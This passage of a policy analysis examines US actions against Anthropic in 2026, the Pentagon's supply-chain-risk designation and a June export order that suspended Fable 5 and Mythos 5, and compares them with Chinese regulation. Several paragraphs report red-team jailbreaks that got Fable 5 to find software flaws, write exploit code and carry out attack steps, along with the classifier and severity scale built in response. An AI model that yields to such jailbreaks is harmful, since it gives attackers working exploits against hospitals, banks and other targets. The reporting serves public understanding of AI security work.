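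On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

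The rulings are legally compatible because the courts applied different laws, but they disagree about the danger. The majority's concern is real, because the developer of any regularly updated model keeps some influence over it. But that is equally true of the Pentagon's other AI suppliers, so a measure aimed at this danger would have covered all of them. The government instead singled out the company that had publicly refused to allow two uses.

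The government could answer that a supplier's willingness to use its influence matters as much as having it, and that only Anthropic had drawn these lines in public. That is reasonable, but the government would come close to conceding the California judge's point, because Anthropic showed its willingness by speaking. Anthropic also argued in its final brief that the Pentagon had "abandoned" part of its original case, according to MLex's *US DoD pivot undermines supply chain risk designation, Anthropic says*, though a litigant can be expected to say that about its opponent.

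### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software against hackers.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers that evening and left its older models running. A source told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull its newest model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*.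 Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that officials gave no specific reasons in the letter and had offered only verbal evidence.

The officials were worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Through prompting, Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The red-team lead at Britain's AI Security Institute had also announced on 9 June that his team had extracted malicious answers from Fable 5 within hours. After two more days of work, the team could sometimes make the model carry out several steps of an attack itself. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported these results but said it was unclear whether they had anything to do with the order.

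The government had reason to take a jailbreak seriously. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model and nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 is the same model behind filters, so anyone who completely bypassed the filters would have access to those skills. A jailbreak can also spread quickly, since it is often just text that people can copy. Stopping a product that had been on sale for three days did much less harm than a wave of attacks on hospitals or banks would have.

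Anthropic replied that the Amazon technique was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It later tested the same tasks on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model tested could write the exploit code, even Anthropic's small and much older Haiku 4.5. The company warned that applying the government's standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases.

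Anthropic has the better argument about the Amazon report. Foreigners barred from Fable 5 could still get the same results from a Chinese model, so the order kept little from them. Anthropic's account of the British findings is weaker. On 12 June it stated that nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak, even a narrow one, that led to a harmful result, but a British official had publicly described malicious responses three days earlier. Both statements can be true if the institute had not yet sent Anthropic the details, or if Anthropic judged the responses harmless. Still, officials who had read the British announcement would have had reason to doubt the company's assurances.

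Over the weekend Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington. On 26 June the government allowed it to restore access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that weeks of talks had brought "significant progress". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over when the other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones, would get Mythos 5 back.

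The main technical change was a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic would very probably have built such a filter if officials had simply asked, so the shutdown itself added little safety.

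### From voluntary review to control over access

The United States already had a milder procedure when it issued the June order. Ten days earlier, on 2 June, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models. Anthropic had worked with officials on that approach for weeks. After the dispute, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, computing power for government tests, and staff for joint research.

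By July the government had gone from testing models to choosing who could use them. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the partner lists of Project Glasswing and of OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

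After the June order, officials hardly needed to threaten companies to get them to accept reviews. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 30-day review costs a company $300 million in delayed sales, and refusing it carries a one-in-five chance of a shutdown costing $2 billion. The expected cost of refusing is $400 million, so the company volunteers for the review. If it thought the chance of a shutdown was only one in ten, the expected cost would be $200 million and it would refuse. The June order probably raised every developer's estimate of that chance, much as the memory of punishment does among Chinese platforms.

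In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the resulting arrangement as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other foreign governments.

The American system is less transparent than the Chinese one about what companies must do. A developer in Hangzhou can look up how many test questions its chatbot must answer and what share of the answers must be acceptable. An American start-up may not know whether the framework applies to it. But the American system has so far concentrated on dangerous hacking skills, a severe hazard that a Chinese chatbot's filing can omit entirely.

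### What the actions cost Anthropic

Anthropic first described the potential costs in court, while seeking quick relief. It argued that it could lose billions of dollars because of an "unprecedented campaign of retaliation", according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. It repeated the warning to investors in its prospectus, which listed the February order, the designation and the June restrictions. The company wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the February events, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies routinely warn investors about policy changes, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) pointed out, so the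 warning is weak evidence of an actual loss.

Anthropic's results so far show little damage from the government's action. Revenue rose to $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but growth slowed and the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. The June shutdown seems an unlikely cause, since it fell entirely within the profitable second quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to the cost of computing power rented at short notice.

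In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slower growth to stronger competition from OpenAI, customers' dislike of several Claude models, a possible seasonal dip and worries about how long Anthropic keeps customers' data. As a safety measure, Anthropic stores Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it has acknowledged that this has real downsides with customers. This voluntary precaution may therefore have hurt Anthropic's business more than the June order did, although nobody has published a figure for either.

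The lost revenue can be roughly estimated from Mowshowitz's figure of 45% third-quarter growth, which used a slightly lower early revenue figure of $16.8 billion. That implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, or roughly $2.3 billion over 18 days. If Fable 5 would have brought in a fifth of that, and half of those customers used older Claude models in the meantime, Anthropic lost about $230 million, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. Both shares are guesses, but even much higher ones would leave the loss small for a company growing this fast.

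Anthropic's funding did not visibly suffer. A round completed after the designation valued the company at $965 billion, according to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for Proposed IPO*. By October it had raised a total of $141 billion and still had $131 billion. An event study like the one on Alibaba is not possible because Anthropic had no listed shares. Some consumers rewarded the company for the dispute. On 28 February, the day after Trump's post, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store, LightSource reported.

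Courts only partly explain why Anthropic did better than the Chinese platforms. Demand for AI was booming, most of Anthropic's customers had nothing to do with the military, and no official tried to abolish its main business, as Beijing did with the tutoring companies. The contrast is clearer in the stock listings, since Chinese regulators stopped Ant's two days before trading was due to begin, while Anthropic published its registration statement on 26 October, during its fight with the Pentagon, and added its third-quarter results a week later.

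### Research, releases and state priorities

The two American actions changed the conditions under which Anthropic releases its models. Neither was aimed at the company's research, and it went on releasing stronger models during the autumn. Officials now see the most capable models and their safeguards earlier and, if CNBC's sources are right, approve the first users of models with dangerous skills. This is closer to the filing that delayed Baidu's Ernie Bot in 2023 than to the antitrust cases, because the state controls access to the market and does not interfere with research.

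Anthropic responded very differently to the two actions. In the dispute over military use, it refused to drop its limits and went to court. In June, it complied within hours, negotiated, and then promised to set up teams to work on "shared government priorities". This was partly because the military dispute touched a principle it had defended in public, while in June it shared the government's aim of keeping hacking tools from criminals. Anthropic had also cooperated with government testers for nearly two years before June. It would probably have made some of its new promises anyway, so they are weak evidence that pressure made it follow state priorities.

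Other companies may have learned more from the military dispute. Experts quoted in Northeastern Global News' *Anthropic supply chain risk designation could chill innovation, experts say* (2026) thought the government might be using its supply-chain powers as leverage in negotiations, and an analyst told Fortune of a "chilling effect". A developer that wants military contracts can now estimate what it could lose by setting its own limits. If the effect is real, contracts that competitors sign after March 2026 should allow uses they previously refused. Most such contracts are secret, so outsiders may never see the change.

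### Leaving the country

Anthropic has shown no sign of moving abroad. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists a Delaware company with its offices in San Francisco and a planned Nasdaq listing. Moving would not have avoided the June order, because sending the models to a foreign subsidiary would itself have given foreigners access to them. American and Chinese controls both apply to the technology wherever the company goes, as Manus found in Singapore.

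China reportedly kept Manus's founders in the country, and some DeepSeek staff could not travel freely. The American order did not restrict travel, but it cut foreign employees off from their own company's models. This might give foreign researchers at American laboratories a reason to work elsewhere, while the Chinese limits mainly give researchers abroad a reason not to come home. Neither effect has been measured, and an 18-day ban is unlikely to have caused many researchers to leave.

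Foreign customers have a more immediate reason to react. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, developers and their customers now need to consider checking users' nationality. A bank in Frankfurt that built a service on Fable 5 lost it overnight through no fault of its own. It might now keep an open-weight model in reserve, because no government can switch off a copy that runs on the bank's own computers. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so abrupt American controls could increase foreign demand for Chinese AI.

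### Effects on safety work

The June order produced some real safety work. Besides the classifier, Anthropic set up round-the-clock monitoring of reported jailbreaks and a public programme through which researchers can submit them. It also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that uses four criteria to rate how serious a jailbreak is.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
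|---|---|---|
| Gain in capability | Weaker, widely available tools can do the same | Speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works for a narrow target | Works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of use in an attack | Needs skilled prompting and many attempts | Works at the first or second try |
| Ease of discovery | Needs specialist knowledge | Already public |

The Amazon technique shows how much the weighting of these criteria matters. According to Anthropic, it amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, so it would score high on ease of use. It would score close to zero on capability because weaker models did the same work. Giving most weight to capability makes sense, since even an easy technique adds little danger if it only provides what everyone already has. But the companies drafting the scale also sell the models it will be used to judge, just as Chinese developers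 helped to write the chatbot standard.

A shutdown can also discourage people from looking for problems or reporting them. Officials acted on the work of researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models and is its partner in Project Glasswing. The next researcher who finds a narrow jailbreak will know that reporting it could take a product away from hundreds of millions of people. Chinese companies learned from the Log4j penalty to inform the state promptly, but companies could learn from the American case not to tell the government about a problem until they have a fix. Anthropic has publicly promised the opposite, but it is unclear whether companies that made no such promise will still report bad results.

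The Pentagon's action bears on safety more directly, because it penalised a company for limiting dangerous uses of its own product. Anthropic warned in its registration statement that its views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). Mowshowitz found that the company played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety in that document. Political fear could explain this, but so could a wish to reassure investors. The amended filing of early November added more text on AI safety, which suggests that the company has not decided to keep quiet about it.

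### Whether courts, press and open dissent helped

Anthropic could contest both actions openly, but they were still abrupt. The June order gave the company less notice than any of the main Chinese targets had between the first formal step against them and the main measure.

| Action | Notice | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to Ant's listing, 2020 | 1 day | Ant had still not listed in 2023 |
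| Removal of Didi's app, 2021 | 2 days | 18 months |
| Supply-chain-risk designation, 2026 | 4 days from Hegseth's announcement to the date on the letters | One designation struck down after almost 6 months, the other in force after 8 |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | About 90 minutes | 18 days |

The export controls lasted a much shorter time than the Chinese measures, but no judge ended them. Anthropic regained its models by negotiating and adding a filter, much as a Chinese company would have tried to do. Publicity probably helped. The company published its objections the same evening, and within two days newspapers had identified the Amazon report behind the order. Officials then had to defend a worldwide shutdown over flaws that older models could find. They also had an economic reason to give way, because the order hurt one of America's leading AI companies and its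 customers. Beijing had a similar reason when it eased its campaign in 2022.

The courts moved slowly and disagreed. Anthropic waited five and a half months for the California judgment and then lost in the appeals court four weeks later. By mid-June the Pentagon had replaced Claude in most of its work, and a later victory will not automatically restore those contracts. That month, Hegseth wrote that the department had kicked the company out of its building "forever". In March, former military and intelligence officials had published an open letter against the designation, with no visible effect on policy.

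The Pentagon's designation was easier to predict than the June order because the Pentagon had repeatedly threatened it, although few would have expected the president to extend the ban to every agency. The June order surprised Anthropic even though the company had spent weeks working with the government on AI security. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, took the order as further evidence that the country needs a more stable system of regulation. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law. Congress had not created such a process, and the framework the administration wrote instead is secret.

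Open dissent most affected the people and companies that spoke out. Jack Ma withdrew from public view after his speech and later gave up control of Ant. Dario Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon, sued it, and remained chief executive. Under the registration statement, a company owned by Amodei and the other co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters after the listing.
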